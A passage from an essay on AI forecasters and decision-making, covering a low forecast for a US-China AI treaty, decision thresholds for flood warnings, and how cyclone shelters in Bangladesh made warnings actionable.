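Even people who admire forecasts can resist unwelcome ones. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, which Alexander's own movement had spent money and effort pursuing. They put its chances at 1 and 2.2 per cent. Alexander did not give up on the treaty, reasoning that the systems probably do not forecast such unusual events well, but admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's failure to trust AI forecasters. The reasoning is defensible, because the systems earned their good record on shorter-term and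 more ordinary questions. A treaty could also be valuable enough to justify the effort even at a 1 per cent chance.

*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI advisers with good judgement might recognise uncontrolled, self-accelerating AI progress as dangerous and advise against it. A company racing its competitors would have a strong incentive to find fault with that advice.

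A better forecast reduces harm only if it changes what someone does. In *Counterpart*, AlexCsaky imagines an official with a few hours to decide whether to issue a severe flood warning. If a warning costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of damage in a flood, the official should issue it whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 5 per cent. A tool that corrects the estimate from 4 to 6 per cent would therefore change the decision, but one that corrects it from 10 to 20 per cent would not.

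People also need a way to act on warnings. In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Forecasters had tracked the storm, but most people in its path had no strong building to shelter in. In November 2007 a cyclone of similar strength killed about 3,400 people there, by the official count. By then Bangladesh had built shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings and help people evacuate. A grid operator could similarly decide in advance which forecasts of high voltage require it to connect more reactors, and authorise the staff on duty to connect them.
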